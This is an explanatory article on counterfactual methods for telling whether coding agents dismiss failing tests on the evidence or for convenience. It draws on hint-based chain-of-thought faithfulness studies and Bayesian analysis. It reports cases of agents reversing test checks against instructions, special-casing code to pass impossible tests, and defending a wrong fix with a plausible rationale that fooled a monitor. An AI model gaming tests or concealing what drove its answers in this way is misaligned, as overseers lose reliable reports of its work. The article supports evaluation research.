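# Counterfactual tests of whether a coding agent dismisses a failing test because of the evidence or because it is convenient

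## What does it mean to dismiss a failing test, and why can one transcript not show the reason?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software largely on its own. It checks its work by running tests, which are small automatic checks on what a program does. When a test fails, the agent must decide whether the program or the test is at fault. Sometimes it concludes that the test is at fault and moves on. It may be right or mistaken. Either way, it may have reached that conclusion because doing so let it finish, regardless of the evidence. Counterfactual tests are experiments for telling these cases apart. A researcher runs the agent again with one circumstance changed, such as the correctness of the test or the benefit of rejecting it, and checks whether the agent's judgement changes too.

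### Code, tests and specifications

A coding agent consists of a large language model, which is a system trained on text that produces text, and software that lets the model act on files. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of why such agents succeed and fail, describes them as reading a problem report in ordinary language, exploring a project's files, running code and tests, and refining a patch (a proposed change to the code) as they go. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Google that starts from the log of a failing test and the developer's latest change. It can take up to 100 steps of searching, editing, building and testing, and takes about 21 on average. The record of all these steps is the transcript. It often includes the agent's written reasoning, which is text the model generates along the way about what it has found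 and what it will do next.

A specification states what the code should do. Suppose it asks for a function f that doubles any number, so that f(2) is 4. A unit test checks one small piece of behaviour. Here, it runs f on the input 2 and compares the answer with a value that somebody wrote down beforehand, which programmers call the "expected" value. A valid test expects 4, so a test that expects 5 is wrong. Both tests come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark that alters tests so that they contradict the specification.

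| f(2) returns | The test expects | Result of the test run | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | pass | nothing |
| 3 | 4 | fail | the code |
| 4 | 5 | fail | the test |
| 5 | 5 | pass | both |

A failure therefore shows that the code and the test disagree, but not which one is wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which presents an agent that writes its own tests, reports that the agent sometimes changed correct code to satisfy a mistaken test and sometimes threw out a valid test to accommodate faulty code. Together, these two errors made up less than 10% of its failed cases. In most failed cases, much as in the last row of the table, the code passed the tests that the agent had generated but failed the project's own tests, which the agent had not seen.

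### Grounds for dismissing a failure

A dismissal is any claim that nobody needs to act on a failing test. The most direct justification is that the test is wrong, as a test that expects 5 is wrong about f. An agent's validity verdict is its stated judgement on whether a test correctly checks what the specification requires. The other common justifications are about the failure, not the test's content.

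One of these is that the test is flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) describes a test of a cryptocurrency trading site that had to wait for live price data. It failed 44 times and passed 3 times on a single version of the code. If the runs were independent, there was about an even chance that ten in a row would fail, so an agent could run the test ten times and still wrongly conclude that it always fails.

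An agent may also claim that the failure is unrelated to its change. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) distinguishes flaky failures from unrelated ones, which are genuine and repeatable but have a cause outside the change under review. Or the agent may claim that the test was already failing, which is the easiest claim to check because the agent can run the tests without its change. In a transcript from *ANTE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to predict the results of their actions, the agent noted that 13 tests failed without its change, all from network errors, and concluded that it had introduced no new failure. Before the agent starts, Google's system skips known flaky tests and those that were already failing, so the agent has fewer of these decisions to make.

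An outside reader can often grade how well the record supports a dismissal. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software over several stages, labels each claim that a failure is unrelated or pre-existing as supported by a baseline test, unverified, or contradicted by the transcript. It also distinguishes dismissing a failure from ignoring one, where the agent gives no reason. But an unverified claim may still be true, and none of the labels shows why the agent made the claim.

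Many dismissals are correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that outdated test data, an unstable test or a badly formed task can make correct work look defective, and advises ruling these out before blaming the agent. Other dismissals are poor excuses. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports cases of agents dismissing tests that had timed out, when the delay was a sign that something in the program was making it hang.

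An agent's verdict on a test also doesn't determine what it does next. Given the valid test of f, an agent can accept that the test is valid and still evade it by writing code that returns 4 when the input is 2 and nonsense for every other number. Given the wrong test, it can report the problem and stop, as the instructions in *ImpossibleBench* ask. It can also recognize that the test is wrong and then break the rules, as Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, did in an example from Zhong and colleagues. The altered test, from a machine-learning library, required two references to the same Python class to be different objects. The agent correctly explained in a comment why that could not be expected, then reversed the check so that the test would pass, although its instructions forbade changing the tests. A researcher who counted only edited tests would group this agent with agents that had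 rejected valid tests.

### Correct, mistaken or motivated

Suppose an agent writes that it left the code alone because the test of f expects the wrong value. The agent may have dismissed the test because of the evidence or because doing so was convenient, and these two explanations differ in what the agent would have written in other circumstances.

In a correct dismissal, the agent objects because the test expects 5, and would not have objected had it expected 4. In an honest error, the agent rejects a valid test, but would do so even if it meant hours of extra work. For example, it might have misread "double" as "add one" and concluded that f(2) should be 3. In a motivated dismissal, the agent objects because rejecting the test lets it avoid or gain something. Without that benefit, it would not object, even if the specification, code, test and result were the same.

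An agent can dismiss a failing test because it is convenient and still be correct. If it calls every inconvenient test wrong, it will be right whenever such a test really is wrong. An answer key can therefore show whether the verdict was accurate, but not, by itself, whether it depended on the evidence or on convenience.

Here "motivated" describes what a verdict depends on, and makes no claim about feelings or conscious intent. Training could produce this dependence without anything resembling a wish. Redwood Research's author guesses that failing tests went along with poor reward during training, so models learned to avoid seeing them. The author also finds it hard to tell whether agents believe the excuses they give for stopping early, and allows that some of the behaviour may be innocent error that more capable models would outgrow. The definition leaves open whether agents believe their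 excuses, which is an advantage because there is no settled way to find out. The difference between error and motive still matters in practice, because a more capable model should misread fewer specifications, but there is less reason to expect capability alone to stop verdicts from favouring whatever ends the task. Greater capability might well make the excuses better.

### The "backward compatibility" transcript

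One case from *ImpossibleBench* shows how little the wording of an explanation can settle. Django is a framework for building websites, and its settings specify which MySQL database to open. The task is based on *MySQL backend uses deprecated "db" and "passwd" kwargs*, a report by a Django user, gopackgo90. Django was still using two option names, "db" and "passwd", that the software connecting it to MySQL had marked as deprecated, meaning outdated and due for removal. The agent had to make Django use the replacements, "database" and "password".

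Zhong and colleagues altered a test for this task so that, when a site's settings contained both the old name and the new one, the test expected the value stored under the old name, "db". This contradicted both the specification and the test's name, which still described the non-deprecated keys as preferred.

Claude Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model, first wrote correct code, which looked for "database" and used "db" only if the new name was missing. When the altered test failed, the agent swapped the order so that "db" took priority. It wrote in its reasoning that the test expected the "db" value because the existing code supported nothing else, and that after the fix "we should still maintain backward compatibility". Backward compatibility means that a new version keeps working for people whose settings suit the old one.

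This agent accepted a wrong test and changed the code to fit it, which is the reverse of dismissing a test. Its reasons are just as unclear, though, because accepting the test was the convenient choice. The instructions told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, and stopping would have left the task unfinished.

Someone with only the transcript could believe the explanation, because compatibility is a real concern in this part of Django. The file in question, *client.py*, still accepts "db" as a fallback in version 5.2.5. Another model, Claude Opus 4, checked the transcript for cheating and judged the change legitimate, reasoning that the justification was plausible and the final code supported both names. That judgment conflicts with the specification, because a fix meant to retire the old names should not give one of them priority.

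The agent may have made an honest mistake. If the old code read only "db", as the agent wrote, then a site with both names in its settings had been getting the "db" value, and putting "db" first would preserve that behavior. An agent could reach that choice by taking a sound principle too far, with a failing test pointing the same way.

The transcript is also consistent with a motivated verdict. The first version of the code already served every site that had only the old name, so the swap did not help them. The agent made the swap after the test failed, and the swap made the test pass. But that timing is weak evidence of motive, because an agent with no stake in the outcome might also reconsider its code after a failure.

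Zhong and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the model crafted the justification intentionally or simply misunderstood the task. A third possibility, between these two, is that the verdict depended on convenience but the agent did not intend to deceive. This fits the agent's words as well as the other two explanations do.

Some transcripts are far more revealing. In another version of the same Django task, the test required two different answers for identical settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that recognised the test's exact settings, counted the calls, and returned a different database name on the second call. Such code has no use outside the test, so a reader can see what the agent was doing without an experiment. A transcript is harder to interpret when the agent gives a reason that a competent programmer might also have given.

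Reading an agent's reasoning more closely does not settle why it dismissed a failing test. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) treats written reasoning as a proxy for an agent's understanding, which nobody can observe directly. In one of its examples, an agent submitted a faulty patch after claiming that the existing code handled every e-mail field of a certain kind, when it handled only the first two. The false claim explains the faulty patch well enough, but it does not show why the agent made the claim or whether it would have done so if the claim had meant more work. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how agents can improve from their own runs, includes a relevant rule that an agent's explanation of its run should be treated as a hypothesis, even when the run succeeded. One transcript cannot distinguish motivated dismissal from honest error because the two differ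 in what the agent would have done under other conditions, and the transcript records only what happened under the actual ones.

A researcher can create those other conditions by changing one circumstance and checking whether the verdict changes. With f, the researcher can change the expected value from 5 to 4, or keep the test and change whether the code passes it. The researcher can also present the same code as somebody else's work, or change only what the agent gains by rejecting the test. *ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a related idea to agents' failures in general. It builds new tasks that keep the suspected cause of an error but change the surroundings, then runs the same agent to see whether the error returns. For the Django case, the researcher could show Claude Opus 4.1 the same specification, code, test and failure report, but count reporting a flawed test as finishing the job. If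 the model still defended the "db" value, misunderstanding would be the better explanation, whereas pointing out the contradiction would point to convenience. The failure report has to stay in both versions because a failure is itself evidence about the test, so removing it would change the evidence as well as the incentive. A model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the researcher has to compare rates over many runs.

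## How do biasing-feature studies detect an influence that an explanation leaves out?

Researchers have already used this method on multiple-choice questions. They add a biasing feature to a question, which is something that should not affect the answer, such as a user's remark that option B is correct. They compare the model's answers with and without the feature, then check whether the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, mentions it. If the answer changes with the feature and the reasoning never mentions it, the comparison has revealed an influence that neither transcript shows by itself.

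### Two prompts for every question

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. They gave each model two versions of a prompt that differed only in the biasing feature. In one test, the prompt showed solved examples before the real question, and the biased version reordered the options in those examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. In the other, the biased version included a user's suggestion that a particular option was correct.

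The comparison is most informative when the feature points to a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with plain prompts, but only 50 with prompts that nudge it towards a wrong option. Because the questions are the same, the nudge explains the drop, apart from some random variation. A single wrong answer to a biased prompt would be much weaker evidence, because the model might have got that question wrong anyway.

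According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), both models often chose the option that the reordering favoured, and their explanations never mentioned the order. When the favoured option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. In an example from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-3.5 answered a plain prompt by reasoning that oil spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. With a biasing feature in the prompt, a model can argue just as coherently for a different option. The paper therefore treats an explanation as unfaithful if it conflicts with the model's behaviour on other inputs. An argument about nutrients implies that the model would give the same answer if nobody had suggested another, and the second prompt tests this.

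Sometimes a reader can spot the problem from the explanation alone, without a second prompt. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (2025) found many explanations in which the model reasoned accurately towards the right answer and then gave the biased one. A coherent argument, like the Django agent's appeal to backward compatibility, has no such contradiction, so the reader still needs the second prompt to detect an influence.

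### Six hints for reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering, which gives the models more room to mention a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the models do mention hints. They inserted six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) later tested similar hints on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table describes Chen and colleagues' hints as they appear in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from Redwood Research, with X standing for the hinted option.

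| Hint | What Chen and colleagues added to the prompt | How often the reasoning acknowledged Young's version after the answer switched to X |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Somebody's opinion that the answer is X | 53.9% |
| Consistency | An earlier reply in which the model had supposedly answered X | 35.5% |
| Visual marker | Ten solved examples with a black square beside the chosen option | no comparable figure |
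| Metadata | Data about the question, including an answer field containing X | 69.9% |
| Leaked grader | Program code that accepts only X | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | A statement that the model has broken into the system and that the answer is X | 79.4% |

Chen and colleagues asked each question without a hint and then with one. If the model switched to the hinted option, they counted it as having used the hint, with a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space was probably not the reason. In a further experiment, training made models use hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025)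 found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

Young found higher acknowledgment rates. The 12 models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times on the five hints that a judge model could assess, and they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints were part of the reason.

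The Redwood replication found that all thirty models it tested, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, still followed some incorrect hints. Anthropic had reported that these tests no longer worked on several newer Claude models because those models had largely stopped following hints. The black-square marker led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the wrong answer on 24% of eligible questions, although a user's opinion hardly affected its answers. The GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates of following incorrect hints and rarely mentioned them. They may have mentioned hints more often than the results show, because the newer models show only a summary of their reasoning, which can omit a mention that the full text contained. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

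### The effect of a hint and the rate of admission

These studies measure two different quantities. One is the effect of the hint on the answer:

effect = share of runs giving the hinted answer with the hint − share giving it without the hint

The other is the admission rate, which concerns the explanations:

admission rate = switches to the hinted answer whose explanation credits the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

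Suppose a model chooses the hinted option on 10 of 100 questions without the hint. With the hint, it chooses that option on the same 10 questions and 30 others, so the effect is 30 percentage points. If 9 of the 30 explanations for the switched answers cite the hint as a reason, the admission rate is 30%. Researchers can measure the effect without reading the explanations, because it depends only on the answers.

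In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), simple hints that gave the correct answer made models more accurate, but the models' reasoning often acknowledged the hint less than 10% of the time. Counting only acknowledgements would have missed most of the influence.

How often a hint changes a model's answer is also a poor guide to how often the model leaves the hint out of its reasoning. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) planted wrong answers in the metadata of GPQA questions that each model could usually answer by itself. All eleven models chose the planted answer more often than they did without the hint. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hints most often, but left them out of its reasoning at a middling rate. GPT-5.5 left them out most often, but was only moderately easy to sway.

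*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that software around a model can also achieve a perfect admission rate without changing the model, provided that the software correctly recognises which explanations credit the hint. If it removes the hint before the final answer whenever the explanation does not credit it, the only hinted answers left are those that credit the hint. The perfect rate does not show how many such answers remain.

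The admission rate also depends heavily on which classifier or judge reads the explanations. When Young ran a second classifier over the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place out of twelve to first. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, therefore recommends reporting the range across several classifiers. In the Redwood replication, two judges read the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, and the older one, Claude 3 Opus, found far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8. The Claude 3 Opus figure was close to the one Chen and colleagues had published, so part of the disagreement over DeepSeek-R1 may come from the choice of judge. Measuring the effect avoids this problem because it only requires comparing one letter with another.

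A model can change its answer simply because it is asked again, which makes the effect of a hint harder to measure. The Redwood replication took questions that models had answered wrongly and asked them again without a hint, five times in all. On about 41% of them, the model was right at least once. If a correct hint had been present, some of those improvements would have been wrongly attributed to it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dealt with this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by using hard mathematics problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten. The problems had whole-number answers and no list of options, so guessing was very unlikely to succeed.

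The measured effect of the hint is easier to correct, by also running the plain prompt many times and subtracting its result from the hinted one. The admission rate is harder to correct because someone must decide, for each answer, whether the hint caused the switch.

### Does silence make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly classify explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A model's computation is spread across a large network, so any short account of it must omit a great deal. In their own version of the test, with three fairly small models, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers did not mention the hint. They then examined those explanations in other ways.

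One check was to replace the explanation with three dots. If the answer changed, the explanation had influenced it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful explanations in many settings, and for 60% in one.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one explanation in a group of k would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for Google's Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 90% with groups of 16. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because they expect a model with more opportunities to eventually mention what influenced it. But repeated sampling alone can produce the same rise, since a model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its runs has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. They reply that the curves for small models stayed almost flat with the metadata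 and black-square hints, so the kind of hint must matter. It probably does, though a very low rate of mention would also give a nearly flat curve. A mention elsewhere in the group also doesn't help a user who sees only one explanation.

Their best evidence comes from swapping explanations between prompts. They gave the model the plain question together with the explanation it had written for the hinted one, and measured

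indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the hinted explanation) − P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the plain explanation)

With the professor's hint, the hint's effect through the explanation was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the explanations did not mention the professor. The direct effect, measured by adding the hint while keeping the plain explanation, was often similar in size.

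This is a good reason not to dismiss such explanations as something added after the decision. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reaches a similar view. It suggests that the model leaves out the hint because sentences in a chain of thought mostly help it reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help. The hint still influences the answer by shaping the argument that leads to it. Similarly, an agent's objection to a test might produce its verdict, but the agent might have arrived at that objection only because the test was inconvenient.

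Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their judge model was weak. It found only 31% of the explanations that mentioned the hint, so the 80% figure is unreliable. Their other results held when they kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

METR makes a more practical case for reading explanations. It gave a second model the problem and the first model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well on simple clues, which the first model often didn't mention in its reasoning. But the first model could not solve these problems without help, and a correct answer with no real derivation is easy to notice. A false reason for ignoring a test may be much harder to distinguish from a genuine one.

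METR also found that models almost always showed their steps when a hint was too complicated to work out silently, with only three possible exceptions in 21,272 such runs. That is reassuring about behaviour that requires complex reasoning, but an agent can call a test flaky without any. Dismissals are therefore closer to the simple hints, which models often follow without mentioning them.

### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

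An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps somebody predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases came from real data and differed from the original in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain.

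Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, its errors fall from 30% to 21%, which is a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases in health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

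Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Only the second case shows that the model did not follow the principle its first explanation seemed to state.

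Mayne and colleagues criticise hint tests for relying on weaknesses that will disappear as models improve. In support, they quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no viable test of this kind. The Redwood replication found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed hints, so the criticism seems premature, though it may yet prove right.

Even a useful explanation for rejecting a failing test could omit the influence of convenience. Suppose an agent says it rejects the test of f because the test expects 5. A predictor would conclude that the agent would accept the test if it expected 4, and would still reject the original test if doing so meant more work. The first prediction could be right and the second wrong. Mayne and colleagues varied facts about each case but never what the model stood to gain, so their result does not rule out explanations that help predict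 how a model responds to evidence but omit the effect of convenience.

### From hints to failing tests

The paired design needs little change to work for validity verdicts, but the admission rate is much harder to adapt. A judge can check whether an explanation mentions a professor or an answer field, but an agent that dismisses a failing test nearly always mentions the failure, because that is what it is explaining. The prompt might also never state what makes dismissal convenient, so the judge has no particular phrase whose absence would count as concealment.

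Explanations may be least helpful when the convenient verdict is also correct. All thirty models in the Redwood replication credited correct hints in their reasoning less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the author dropped questions that the models sometimes solved unaided. When the hinted answer is right, a model can support it with sound reasoning, so it is unclear whether the hint influenced the answer. Similarly, an agent that rejects a test that really is wrong can give sound reasons even if it rejected the test for convenience.

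The size of an effect in percentage points also depends on how uncertain the model was beforehand. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told three small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was correct, running each model up to 500 times per prompt. They measured the change in log-odds, which for a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The average change was roughly constant for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%. For two of the models, even the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average. An increase of 2 takes a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 90% only to about 98%. If an agent already calls a test wrong nine times out of ten, convenience can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points, so a small difference in percentages can conceal a strong influence.

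Guo and colleagues also found that answers to some questions were much easier to sway than answers to others, no matter who gave the hint. Some tests are probably easier to doubt than others too, so comparing verdicts on the same test is safer than comparing them across two sets of similar tests.

The main difference between hints and failing tests is what each one tells the model about the right answer. Guo and colleagues work this out for a source that is right with probability r on questions with four options, and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. A model that believes this description should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

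log(3r/(1 − r))

At r = 25%, the source is guessing and the change should be zero. Below 25%, the model should move away from the suggestion. Both tested models moved towards it even when the prompt said the source was right 25% of the time, or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other.

An answer that follows a hint from a source that is only guessing is clearly a mistake. Following other hints can be reasonable, because professors are often right about their subjects, and a run of examples with the same correct letter gives some reason to expect that letter again. A failing test gives a better reason than either to change a judgment. An agent that trusted both the code and the test should trust each a little less after a failure, so it can come to doubt the test without any motive for doing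 so. A reward for rejecting the test is closer to the guessing source, because it carries no information about whether the test is correct and so should not change the verdict. How much the failure itself should change the verdict depends on how likely the code and the test each were to be wrong before the agent ran them.

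## When is it reasonable to doubt a test because it failed?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to work out how much a failure should raise an agent's suspicion of a test. The answer depends on how often a wrong test would fail compared with a valid one. A valid test fails mainly when the code is faulty, so the more an agent trusts its code, the more a failure should make it doubt the test.

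### A thousand test runs

Suppose an agent, before running a test, gives its code a probability of 0.8 of being correct and the test a probability of 0.95 of being valid, and treats the two as independent. A valid test never fails correct code and fails faulty code with probability 0.9. An invalid test fails with probability 0.9 whether or not the code is correct. On average, 1,000 such cases would turn out as follows.

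| Test | Code | Cases | Failures | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | correct | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| valid | faulty | 190 | 171 | 19 |
| wrong | correct | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| wrong | faulty | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| all | all | 1,000 | 216 | 784 |

The test is wrong in 45 of the 216 failures, so a failure should raise the agent's estimate of the chance that the test is wrong from 5% to about 21%. A pass should lower it to about 0.6% (5 in 784). A failure should reduce the agent's confidence in its code much more, because the code is correct in only 36 of the 216 failures.

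The same calculation is shorter in terms of odds:

odds that the test is wrong after a failure = odds before × P(failure if the test is wrong) ÷ P(failure if the test is valid)

Before the run, the odds that the test is wrong are 1 to 19. A wrong test fails with probability 0.9 and a valid one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the failure multiplies the odds by 5, giving 5 to 19, or 21% again. Under these assumptions, the multiplier is always 1 ÷ (1 − confidence in the code). With 95% confidence, the multiplier is 20 and the probability that the test is wrong rises to about 51%. With 99% confidence, they are 100 and 84%.

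The numbers depend on some simplifying assumptions. If valid tests also failed correct code 2% of the time because they were flaky, the probability that a failing test is invalid would be slightly lower, at about 19%. The assumption that mistakes in the code and the test are independent matters more. An agent that misreads the specification and then writes both may put the same mistake into each. The test will then pass, so a pass should reassure the agent less than the table suggests.

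### Harsher verdicts without a motive

A researcher might show an agent the same test once passing and once failing, and find that the agent calls the test wrong more often when it fails. In the worked case, an unbiased agent's suspicion is about 33 times higher after a failure than after a pass. A difference alone is therefore no evidence of a motive. The researcher needs to know whether the difference is larger than the failure justifies.

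Yes-or-no verdicts make this harder. Suppose the agent rejects a failing test whenever it thinks the test is more likely wrong than valid. If its confidence in its code rose from 80% to 95%, its estimate of the chance that the test is wrong would rise only from 21% to 51%, but its rejection rate would jump from 0% to 100%.

These figures apply to an agent that hasn't yet examined the test, and a careful reading can outweigh the failure. Suppose the agent compares the test with the specification, using a check that clears every valid test and mistakenly clears one wrong test in 20. If the check clears the test, the odds that the test is wrong fall by a factor of 20. For the agent with 95% confidence in its code, the probability that the test is wrong falls from 51% back to its original 5%.

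An overconfident agent is harder for a researcher to judge, because it rejects tests in the same pattern as a motivated agent would. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of its code when such code is correct only 80% of the time. After a failure, it thinks the test is more likely wrong than not, although wrong tests cause only about 21% of such failures. It will therefore reject many valid tests, mostly when they fail and especially when it trusts the code being tested. This is still an honest error, provided that the agent's confidence doesn't come from convenience.

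Both confidence levels are realistic. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 programming requests taken from the histories of real projects. Each request began in a fresh conversation, using the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests graded the result. The agents completed about 95% of requests in isolation, but only 66% to 84% within the chains, where the code often contained earlier mistakes that nobody had told them about. An agent that assumed the existing code was sound could easily be 95% confident when 80% or less was justified.

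These are success rates for finished work, and code is presumably less reliable halfway through a task, when many tests fail. There is also some direct evidence of overconfidence. Three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations when reviewing code without being told who wrote it.

### How often tests are wrong

The 5% in the worked case was an assumption. Two of the largest counts of faulty tests come from OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks it had used to measure its own models. Both benchmarks use problems that programmers had already solved in open-source projects, and grade an agent's solution with tests the agent has not seen.

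OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so they were not a random sample. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138.

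The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called *get_annotation*, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed before any check could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked for two other faults.

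OpenAI chose these problems because o3 had repeatedly failed them, so 59.4% is closer to the chance that a test is wrong after a strong model has repeatedly failed it than to the chance that any given test is wrong. If all the other problems were sound, 82 of the 500 would be faulty, or about 16%. Bayes' rule predicts a rise like this, from 16% to 59%, because a strong model is more likely to fail a wrong test than a sound one.

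The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, started with all 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for review. AI agents examined the flagged problems and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, with five engineers per problem, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both percentages are calculated as if every unflagged problem were sound.

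Tests that check too little let incomplete work pass, but they would not reject correct code. They were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding them, about a quarter of the benchmark still has a fault that could make correct work fail.

OpenAI was in a similar position to an agent that calls a test wrong after failing it, because its own models were among those that had failed the tests. An outside estimate is therefore useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by somebody who audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%. That is somewhat lower than OpenAI's estimate, but still several times the 5% in the worked case.

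Both audits count problems rather than individual tests, and a single bad test among many can make a problem faulty. In everyday work, an agent also runs many tests that passed on earlier versions of the code. Those earlier passes are some evidence that a test is sound, which a test written for a new feature lacks.

Tests that agents write for themselves have no such record. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a specification alone and ran the suites on correct code that human developers had written. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. A single bad test fails a whole suite, so the error rate per test is lower. If every suite had ten tests with independent errors, 6% to 11% of the tests would reject correct code.

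A failure in one of these suites is weak evidence that the code is faulty. The suites written by Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 failed 84% of the wrong implementations, but also 58% of the correct human-written ones. Those written by Anthropic's Fable 5 failed 13% of the wrong implementations and 44% of the correct ones. The figures for wrong implementations are rough because they come from only 20 projects for GLM-5.2 and 7 for Fable 5.

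The next table shows the probability that a failed test, or a whole failed suite, is wrong, and how much that probability depends on the starting suspicion. The other assumptions are the same as in the worked case.

| Suspicion before the run | Code 50% likely to be correct | Code 80% likely | Code 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 25% | 40% | 63% | 87% |
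| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

An agent that is 80% sure of its code, and knows that half of the test suites it writes reject correct code, should blame the suite after most failures. When an established test with a 1% error rate fails, the same agent should blame the test only one time in 20. A researcher who counts dismissals without knowing where the tests came from could mistake good judgement for bias, or miss a real bias.

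### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists encountered this problem when they studied how people judge research they disagree with. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran an experiment with advanced science students and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, the difference was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

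An unbiased judge could also show this pattern, even though it looks like bias. A scientist with strong evidence for a belief should suspect a study that contradicts it, just as an agent with strong evidence that its code is correct should suspect a test that the code fails. In both cases, the suspicion should grow with the strength of the evidence. The political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green made a general version of this argument in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias* (1999). They showed that some well-known signs of biased learning are compatible with Bayes' rule, and criticised experiments that did not control for what people already believed.

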